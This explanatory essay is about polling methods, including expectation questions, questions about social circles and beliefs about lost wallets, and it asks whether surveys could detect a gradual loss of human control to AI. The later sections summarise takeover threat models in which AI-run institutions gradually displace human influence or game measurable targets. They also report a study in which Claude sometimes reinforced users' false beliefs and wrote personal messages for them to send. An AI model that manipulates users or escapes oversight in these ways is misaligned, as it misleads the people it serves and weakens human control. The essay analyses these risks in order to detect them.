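
### Asking voters who will win

Pollsters usually ask people how they will vote. They can also ask people who they think will win, which draws on whatever each person knows about other voters.

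Suppose 55% of voters in a state support a candidate. One randomly chosen voter's own choice matches the winner 55% of the time. If she instead goes by the majority among herself and ten randomly chosen friends, she is right 63% of the time. The advantage grows when a pollster combines answers. With 38 respondents, the candidate most of them support wins about 73% of the time, and the candidate most of them expect to win does so about 95% of the time, provided that each respondent has a separate random set of friends.

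*Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compared people's voting intentions with the same people's expectations about who would win their state. The data came from American presidential election surveys in ten election years between 1952 and 2008, covering 345 state contests with an average of 38 respondents each. Intentions and expectations pointed to different winners in 76 contests, and the candidate most respondents expected to win won 76% of those.

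To turn expectations into a forecast of vote shares, Rothschild and Wolfers used the formula

vote share = 0.5 + 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(x)

Here x is the share of respondents who expect the candidate to win, and Φ⁻¹(x) converts it into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, if 75% expect a candidate to win, the forecast is that the candidate will get about 60% of the vote. They also made adjusted forecasts, which remove the surveys' lean towards the Democrats and pull extreme results from small samples towards a close race. The errors below leave out 2008.

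| | Own vote | Who will win |
|---|---|---|
| Contests where most respondents pointed to the winner | 69.3% | 80.9% |
| Average error in vote share, unadjusted | 11.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Average error in vote share, adjusted | 5.6 points | 4.2 points |

Much of the expectation question's advantage comes from the tiny samples, since information about friends matters most when a poll reaches few people. Rothschild and Wolfers also collected polls from several countries, typically with about 1,000 respondents. In the last 90 days before an election, the expectation question correctly predicted the winner in 83% of these polls and the own-vote question in 76%. For the American polls alone, the figures were 85% and 81%.

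The expectation question did worse in polls taken more than 180 days before an election, with 48% right compared with 63%. But 86 of those 205 polls were about two Australian elections. Without them, the expectation question did slightly better, at 65% to 61%. Its poor long-range record could therefore be due to two elections that surprised Australians rather than a general weakness.

Expectations can also be steadier than voting intentions. During the 2012 contest for the Republican presidential nomination, polls of voting intentions put five rivals ahead of Mitt Romney at various times, while most people consistently expected him to win. Graefe reports in a post for LSE (2014) that in the final 100 days of the seven presidential elections from 1988 to 2012, forecasts based on expectations had less than half the error of intention polls.

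### What voters know that the news doesn't tell them

The sampling argument works only if voters have separate information. If they all relied on the same newspaper, nearly everyone in a state would expect the same candidate to win. In Rothschild and Wolfers's data, people in the same state often disagreed, and the pattern fitted a model in which most of their information was their own. The typical answer was about as informative as a random poll of eleven people, or of twenty friends who tend to vote alike.

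Voters did favour their own side, since 71% expected their preferred candidate to carry their state. A voter who counts herself and her friends as evidence will lean towards her own candidate even if she reasons perfectly well, so this need not be wishful thinking. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that such reasoning explains about half of the difference between what the two parties' supporters expected. They could also forecast results from the expectations of only one party's supporters, after subtracting that party's usual optimism.

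The answers are less useful when many people make the same mistake. Most respondents expected the loser to win nationally in 1960, 1980 and 2000. In 2016, respondents to a University of Southern California (USC) poll gave Hillary Clinton an average 53% chance of winning and Donald Trump 43%. A single result can't prove such a forecast wrong, but this one gave the loser the better chance. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) suggests that respondents had picked up the media's confidence in Clinton.

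### Asking about people the voter knows

To avoid that influence, Galesic and colleagues asked respondents in two American polls about people they had been in touch with. Respondents estimated what percentage of these friends, family, colleagues and other acquaintances would vote, and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate. The social sampling model assumes that people know their own circle better than they know the country, so these answers should be more accurate than guesses about the nation.

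The 2016 results were mixed. The first two columns below come from a poll of 1,822 people by the research company GfK, and the next two from 2,229 people in the USC poll:

| | GfK, own vote | GfK, circle | USC, own vote | USC, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in candidates' vote shares | 3.3 points | 1.6 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Error in Clinton's lead over Trump | 0.9 points | 4.4 points | 3.6 points | 6.0 points |
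| States with the right winner | 65% | 67% | 61% | 77% |

The circle question halved GfK's average error, mainly by improving the estimate for minor candidates, but it made the estimate of Clinton's lead worse in both polls. Only the USC circle answers gave Trump a majority in the Electoral College, and they did so partly because they overestimated his support. They put him about 4 points ahead in the popular vote, which he lost by 2. An average of more than 3,000 ordinary state polls predicted the winner in 90% of states but missed all five swing states that unexpectedly went to Trump. The circle answers got four of those five right.

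The circle question was more accurate than the own-vote question in both rounds of the 2017 French presidential election. Emmanuel Macron won 66.1% of the vote in the second round, compared with 64.2% predicted by the circle question and 62.3% by the own-vote question. The difference in accuracy was larger for turnout. In the first round, 90% of respondents said they would cast a valid vote for a candidate, but they expected only 75% of their acquaintances to do so, and 76% of voters actually did. Respondents may have been too embarrassed to admit that they wouldn't vote, or may have sincerely overestimated their own resolve.

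Among 1,263 Americans whom the USC poll followed from August 2016 until after the election, answers about friends also helped predict how a person would vote, even after allowing for the vote that person had planned. Expectations about who would win did not improve the prediction further. Friends may have changed each other's minds, or respondents may have noticed doubts in their friends that they shared but hadn't yet admitted.

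Later tests also mostly favoured the circle question. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions even with many political parties* (2022) reports that it predicted the Dutch election of 2017 and the Swedish election of 2018 better than the own-vote question did. Before the final count in the 2020 American election, Galesic wrote that questions about others had largely outperformed the own-vote question overall. But the answers to them wrongly suggested that Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College. The poll had too few respondents in each state for good state forecasts.

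### Lost wallets

Elections happen on a known date and get constant news coverage, but people get much less feedback about whether strangers are honest. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested honesty by handing in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at places such as banks, hotels and police stations in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held a small sum.

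The *World Happiness Report 2025* concluded that lost wallets were returned in experiments about twice as often as people expected. But the survey and the experiments described somewhat different situations. For example, the survey asked about a wallet found by a stranger, while the experimenters gave theirs to an employee at a counter, who may have felt responsible for it. That difference could explain part of the apparent pessimism.

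Expectations that are too low can still rank countries correctly. If the true return rates in two countries are 70% and 40% and people in both expect half the true rate, their answers will be 35% and 20%. But if people in the more honest country expect 25% and those in the other expect 30%, the order is reversed. The ranking is correct only if pessimism varies less between countries than honesty does.

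The Nordic countries are near the top for both expected and actual wallet returns, which suggests that expectations partly reflect real differences. It doesn't show that people can correctly rank countries with similar return rates. People can also get an order wrong. Americans whom Cohn and colleagues asked to predict the results thought wallets with more money would come back less often, but they came back more often.

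Asking people whether they would return a wallet would probably work no better, since few would admit that they would keep one. A survey could instead ask people who have lost a wallet whether they got it back. That would replace a belief about strangers with the respondent's own experience.

### When beliefs about others add information

Beliefs about others are most useful when people have first-hand experience of the subject. Voters have heard their friends talk about politics, but few people learn what happens to strangers' lost wallets. People can also notice changes through the news, which is mostly how Americans noticed the rise in murder in 2020. But when people rely on the news, they tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

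A larger sample doesn't remove such mistakes. If individual errors have a standard deviation of s, and everyone also shares an error with a standard deviation of c, the typical error in the average of n answers is

√(c² + s²/n)

If respondents' individual errors are typically 10 points (s) and the error they share is typically 3 points (c), their average answer will typically be off by 3.2 points with 100 respondents and 3.0 with 10,000. Without the shared error, it would be off by 1 point with 100 respondents and 0.1 with 10,000. Pollsters would therefore gain more from surveying people with different sources of information than from surveying more people who had all followed the same coverage.

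The question also has to be specific enough to check. An analyst can check answers to "What percentage of your acquaintances will vote for Macron?", measure any bias, and subtract it next time. "Is the country on the wrong track?" has no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether this year's gloom is larger than the usual error. Even accurate answers add little when better records already exist. Consumer sentiment, for example, adds little once forecasters have the economic data.

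Own-life ratings are most useful when a problem has already reached many households, as in Egypt. When it has reached only some, it is often better to ask respondents how many of their acquaintances it has affected, such as how many have lost a job in the past year.

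## Whether public pessimism could reveal a gradual loss of control to AI

People usually know whether their friends have lost jobs, but they might find it much harder to notice AI systems taking over decisions in government and business, especially if their own lives stayed comfortable. Two texts from AI safety research describe how people could gradually lose influence this way.

### How institutions could stop depending on people

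*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse orders.

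If AI systems did the work instead, institutions would have less reason to serve people. Suppose a company hands most of its decisions to AI because rivals that have done so are faster and cheaper. As more companies do the same, wages shrink as a share of the economy, and the government gets more of its revenue from the profits of AI companies. Those companies use their wealth to lobby for rules that allow more automation. No AI system has to plan this, because each company and government is following its own incentives. The nearest existing example is a rentier state, which lives off something like oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

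People could grow richer while gradually losing control to AI. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. If an economy's output rose from 100 units to 1,000 while household spending doubled from 70 to 140, the average household could buy twice as much, but households' share of output would fall from 70% to 14%. Most businesses would no longer depend on them as customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

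In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Even so, in a simplified model that the paper presents, wages grow at first and collapse only later, though still before automation is complete. People's ratings of their own lives might therefore give no warning until late in the process.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a different route. AI makes it easier to pursue any goal that can be measured, but many important goals can't be measured well. A police force that wants fewer complaints could use AI to prevent crime, or to hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. Christiano also contrasts improving people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live a good life. If institutions used AI to raise satisfaction scores,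 own-life ratings could go up even if nobody's life had improved.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, finds that these scenarios assume, openly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. The paper is right that a lot depends on this assumption. If progress stalled while people still did most of the work, institutions would still need them.

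### Whether people would notice

Christiano expects much of the public to have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong". There may be strong popular demands for reform, but they are mostly badly aimed. In his account, educated elites disagree about whether things are going well, partly because people really do get richer for a while. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that humans have lost control.

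Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice a gradual loss of control and coordinate to stop it, and answer, "Not necessarily." They mostly discuss why coordination might fail. For example, people might try to protect their jobs through politics while companies used their growing wealth to influence the same politicians. But they also say that economic growth could mask people's loss of influence, and that some kinds of harm may be hard to recognise in advance.

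The two texts therefore suggest different survey results, though both are arguments about a future that nobody has observed. If Christiano is right, people would probably become gloomier about their country without knowing why. In the prosperous version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI-run government might bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, so people could become more satisfied with their country as they lost influence over it.

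### What users of AI assistants notice

Some evidence exists about whether individuals notice when an AI system is leading them astray. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used Claude models to find conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed with users that they were under surveillance. In others, it wrote complete messages for users to send to their partners.

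Such cases were rare. The most common severe kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers think the last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The share of users affected could also be higher than the share of conversations, since someone who has ten conversations a week has about 520 a year.

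To find out how users felt about these exchanges, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down:

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
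| Signs that the user had made a judgment against their own values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

The low ratings partly result from the method, because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. Most people who had adopted such beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, so they had no reason to complain.

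A thumbs up is a weak measure of whether someone felt in control. It applies to a whole conversation, which may have included useful help, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The model's severity ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

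The study is about individuals, while gradual disempowerment is about people's influence over institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two, though their data can't test it. If people who rely on AI assistants produce work that reflects their own values less, and they outcompete people who work without AI, more of the work that shapes the economy and culture could drift away from what people want.

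The results give a reason to be cautious about surveys on AI's personal effects. A pollster could ask whether AI has given "you" more or less control over important decisions in the past year, then ask the same about "people in this country". But someone misled by an AI system might sincerely answer "more control" about themselves. A gap between the two answers would then look like needless worry about other people, even though the personal answer was the mistaken one.

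### Four situations and the answers to expect

The table shows how people would probably answer general questions about their own lives and their country in four situations:

| Situation | Own life | Country |
|---|---|---|
| No serious trouble | Mostly good and steady | Mostly gloomy, but no more than usual |
| Ordinary trouble | Worse in a recession, steady in a political scandal | Gloomier than usual |
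| Lost influence with prosperity | Good, perhaps improving | Gloomier if people sense the loss, otherwise steady or better |
| Lost influence with hardship | Worse | Gloomier than usual |

Ordinary trouble can produce either of the patterns we would expect if people lost influence to AI. A scandal can lower people's ratings of their country but not of their own lives, as we would expect if they lost influence but stayed prosperous. A recession can lower both ratings, as we would expect if the loss of influence also brought hardship.

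Some made-up probabilities show how little a rise in national pessimism would then tell us about AI. Suppose an analyst starts with the probabilities in the first column of figures and then learns that people have become gloomier about their country:

| Situation | Probability before | Chance of deeper gloom | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious trouble | 50% | 20% | 22% |
| Ordinary trouble | 45% | 70% | 70% |
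| Lost influence with prosperity | 3% | 60% | 4% |
| Lost influence with hardship | 2% | 90% | 4% |

The probability of some kind of trouble rises from 50% to 78%, so the pessimism is evidence of trouble. But it barely helps to separate AI from other causes, because lost influence was one ninth as likely as ordinary trouble before the survey and is still about one ninth as likely after it. The 20% chance of a false alarm may also be too low, since most Americans said crime was rising in nearly every year that it fell.

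Adding people's ratings of their own lives doesn't solve the problem. Suppose those ratings stay steady while the national ones fall, as Americans' ratings of their finances did in 2020. Assume the chance of this is 90% if there is no serious trouble or if people have lost influence but stayed prosperous, 50% in ordinary trouble, and 10% if lost influence has brought hardship. The probability of the prosperous version then rises from 4% to 6%, but that of the version with hardship drops below 1%, so the total for lost influence falls slightly, from 8% to 7%. A widening optimism gap would therefore not be evidence of AI disempowerment in general.

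If AI-run institutions seemed to work well, deeper gloom could be evidence against the prosperous version. If the chance of deeper gloom under that version were 30% instead of 60%, observing it would lower that version from one fifteenth as likely as ordinary trouble to one thirty-fifth as likely.

Britain shows how bad the answers can get for ordinary reasons. Fox's *Burnham leading a country* reports that 83% of Britons told Ipsos in March 2026 that the country was heading in the wrong direction and needed major changes, up from 55% in 1989. Satisfaction with their own living standards had fallen from 72% in 1988 to 52%. Both answers have worsened, as they would in the version with hardship. But much of the decline may have happened before AI could have played a part. Ipsos' *Three quarters of Britons say Britain is getting worse* reports that the share who thought Britain was getting worse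 as a place to live was already 49% in June 2010. It reached 80% in November 2025 and has since slipped to 75%. With so many people already pessimistic, a new problem also has limited room to push the figure up.

### Whether the scenarios describe anything new

Companies lobbied governments, officials manipulated statistics and bureaucracies ignored the public long before AI. A sceptic could argue that gradual disempowerment is a new name for these problems, and that people already have remedies for them, such as elections and competition law.

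Christiano accepts much of the comparison. He says that in the short term, the forces taking control away from people would look a lot like corporate lobbying against the public interest. He also thinks people could reasonably argue about whether the purposes AI systems pursued were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence laws and public attitudes as an example of how power in one part of society can corrupt another.

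The best reply is that all these older problems had a limit. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even the cruellest governments needed people to work and to staff their security forces. This left people some influence, and governments that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI systems did all that work, a government could ignore its people indefinitely. Christiano made a similar point in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. He said that once people had delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, the resulting system would be much more powerful than humans, who would eventually be unable to undo the change.

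This reply works only if AI can replace nearly everyone, including police officers and soldiers. If people kept even a few essential jobs, they could still threaten to stop doing them. People can also have political power without working, as pensioners do, and parties compete hard for pensioners' votes. But pensioners live in countries where the government still needs other people's work and taxes, so their example doesn't show what would happen if the government needed nobody's.

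The reply therefore gives a good reason to take the scenario seriously, but if it is right, the scenario is also harder to detect in a poll. The scenario differs from ordinary lobbying mainly in whether people could still reverse the change, and a respondent can't tell that from a bad experience with a company or a council.

### Asking people how much influence they have

Questions about influence are closer to the problem than questions about the country's direction. For Ipsos' *Democratic disconnect?* (2025), 2,185 British adults said how much influence they felt they had over decision-making "in the country as a whole" and "in your local area". These questions are matched, and earlier surveys asked them regularly between 2008 and 2018:

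| | 2008 | Range, 2008 to 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no influence over national decisions | 85% | 79% to 86% | 86% |
| Little or no influence over local decisions | 73% | 72% to 76% | 75% |

The answers have hardly changed in 17 years, despite a financial crisis, Brexit and a pandemic. People's influence may have been stable, or the question may be too crude to detect changes. The earlier interviews were also face to face, while those in 2025 were online. An analyst would do better to watch the share who say they have no influence "at all" over national decisions. It was 40% in 2025, so it has much more room to rise than the combined figure of 86%.

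Another problem with the question is that one person among tens of millions has very little influence over national decisions even in a healthy democracy, so "not very much" may be the right answer. Gradual disempowerment would reduce the influence people have *together*, so a better question would be how far the government changes course when most people want it to.

Answers to other questions in the same survey leave conflicting impressions. The share who agreed that people like them can really change how the UK is run by getting involved in politics fell from about a third in 2018 to a quarter in 2025. But 54% said people like themselves were powerless to change things in the country, compared with 61% in 1989. An analyst who chose one of these questions after seeing the results could report either a decline or an improvement.

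Ipsos also asked respondents whether people like them had more or less influence than 20 years earlier. Asked about power to change things in the country, 43% said less and 14% said more. Asked about influence over the things that happen to them, 39% said less and 19% said more. The shares who said "less" differ by only 4 points, so people who feel they have lost influence don't see the loss as mainly a national problem. This is a reason to doubt that a loss of influence would show up first, and clearly, in answers about the country. But the question relies on people's memory of two decades ago, and the youngest respondents, at 16, hadn't been born.

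Party support affects these answers too. King's College London, which published the same results, reports that 56% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, said they had no influence at all over national decisions, compared with 23% of supporters of Labour, which was in government. A change of government could therefore move the national average even if people had no more or less power than before, as with satisfaction with the country. Researchers should report these answers separately by party for this reason.

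Small differences in wording can shift survey results as much as many years of change. When the polling company Verian asked people about their influence over "the future" of their local area, 82% said they had little or none. That was 7 points more than in the Ipsos survey, which asked about local decision-making, though some of the difference could come from the timing or the sample.

In England, 24% of adults thought in 2024–25 that they could personally influence decisions affecting their area, according to official figures reported by Peters in The MJ, a magazine about local government. The figure was between 25% and 28% from 2013–14 to 2021–22, so a further fall of a point or two would be weak evidence of anything new.

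The *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026) also covers how involved people are in their council's decisions, so researchers can compare people who have taken part in a consultation with those who haven't. People who took part have seen what happened next, and don't have to guess whether the council listens, as someone who has never contacted it would. If they became much less likely to think they had any influence, and others didn't, it would suggest that the council had become less responsive. Researchers could then check how often its decisions changed after a consultation.

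### Asking about government and corporate power

Surveys can also ask who has power. In polling for the British think tank IPPR, presented in *Revealed*, only 6% of people thought voters had the most influence on government decisions, while 53% chose party donors, businesses or lobby groups. This question measures relative influence, so it can detect voters losing influence even when everyone is getting richer. But someone who answers "businesses" would give the same answer whether people or AI systems were running them.

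Resentment of the powerful is also already high. In a poll covered by The Independent's *How Brexit ‘made everything worse’*, 74% of people across the countries surveyed said the current system mainly served a "rich and powerful elite". A pollster could add "AI systems" to the list of possible answers, but few people know how a ministry or a bank makes decisions. Most would have to rely on the news, so a wave of stories about AI could raise the share choosing that answer even if AI's influence had not changed.

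Satisfaction with the system of government has a different weakness, because we don't know whether a gradual loss of control would raise or lower it. People might be less satisfied if they sensed that politicians had lost control, or more satisfied if AI made public services faster. A fall would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary anger at an unpopular government.

Questions about how institutions treat people may work better, because many respondents have some experience of this. Ipsos found that 49% of Britons agreed in 2002 that most public services were ready to listen to complaints, and 26% agreed in 2025. In the 2025 survey, 29% said the same of private companies. Ipsos gives no figures for the years in between, so we can't tell whether the fall came before or after public services began to use modern AI. Asking the question every year from now on would avoid that problem.

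Better still, researchers could be more specific and ask people who have complained in the past year whether a human with the power to change the decision looked at their case. They could use the same wording for councils, government departments and companies, and check the answers against the organisations' own records.

These are the main things that each kind of question would need before a change in the answers could count as evidence:

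| Question | Baseline | Matched wording | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over decisions | Yearly answers by party, over at least one change of government | The same question about one's own life, local area and country, for "you" and for "people together" | How often decisions change after votes, consultations and petitions |
| Satisfaction with the system of government | Yearly answers from supporters and opponents of several governments | The same scale for local and national government, with a separate question about the current leaders | How often officials overturn decisions on appeal, and whether a person reviews them |
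| Corporate power | Yearly answers to a fixed list of who has most influence | The same list for local and national decisions, and the same question about whether a person or an AI system decides | Lobbying records, and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make |

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that could serve as records, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, AI's share of the economy and the complexity of legislation. None of these is an opinion survey. Some would need careful interpretation. Laws, for example, can also become more complex because society has.

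### Asking people who would see it happen

Beliefs about society are most informative when people have first-hand knowledge, and few people see how institutions use AI. Civil servants, loan officers, editors and company directors would probably notice a transfer of control much earlier than the public. Researchers could ask them how often in the past month they had rejected an AI system's recommendation, and whether the decision changed as a result. They could then check the answers against employers' records.

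A fall in rejections could mean that the AI system had improved or that staff had stopped checking its work. To find out which, an organisation could insert some wrong recommendations and count how many its staff caught. If staff caught 80 out of 100 errors one year and only 20 out of 100 equally obvious ones two years later, human oversight would have weakened, even if everyone involved was satisfied with how things were going.

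Outsiders would have to run such tests. An organisation that ran its own could learn to score well without attending more closely to ordinary decisions, much as the police force in Christiano's example could reduce complaints without preventing crime.
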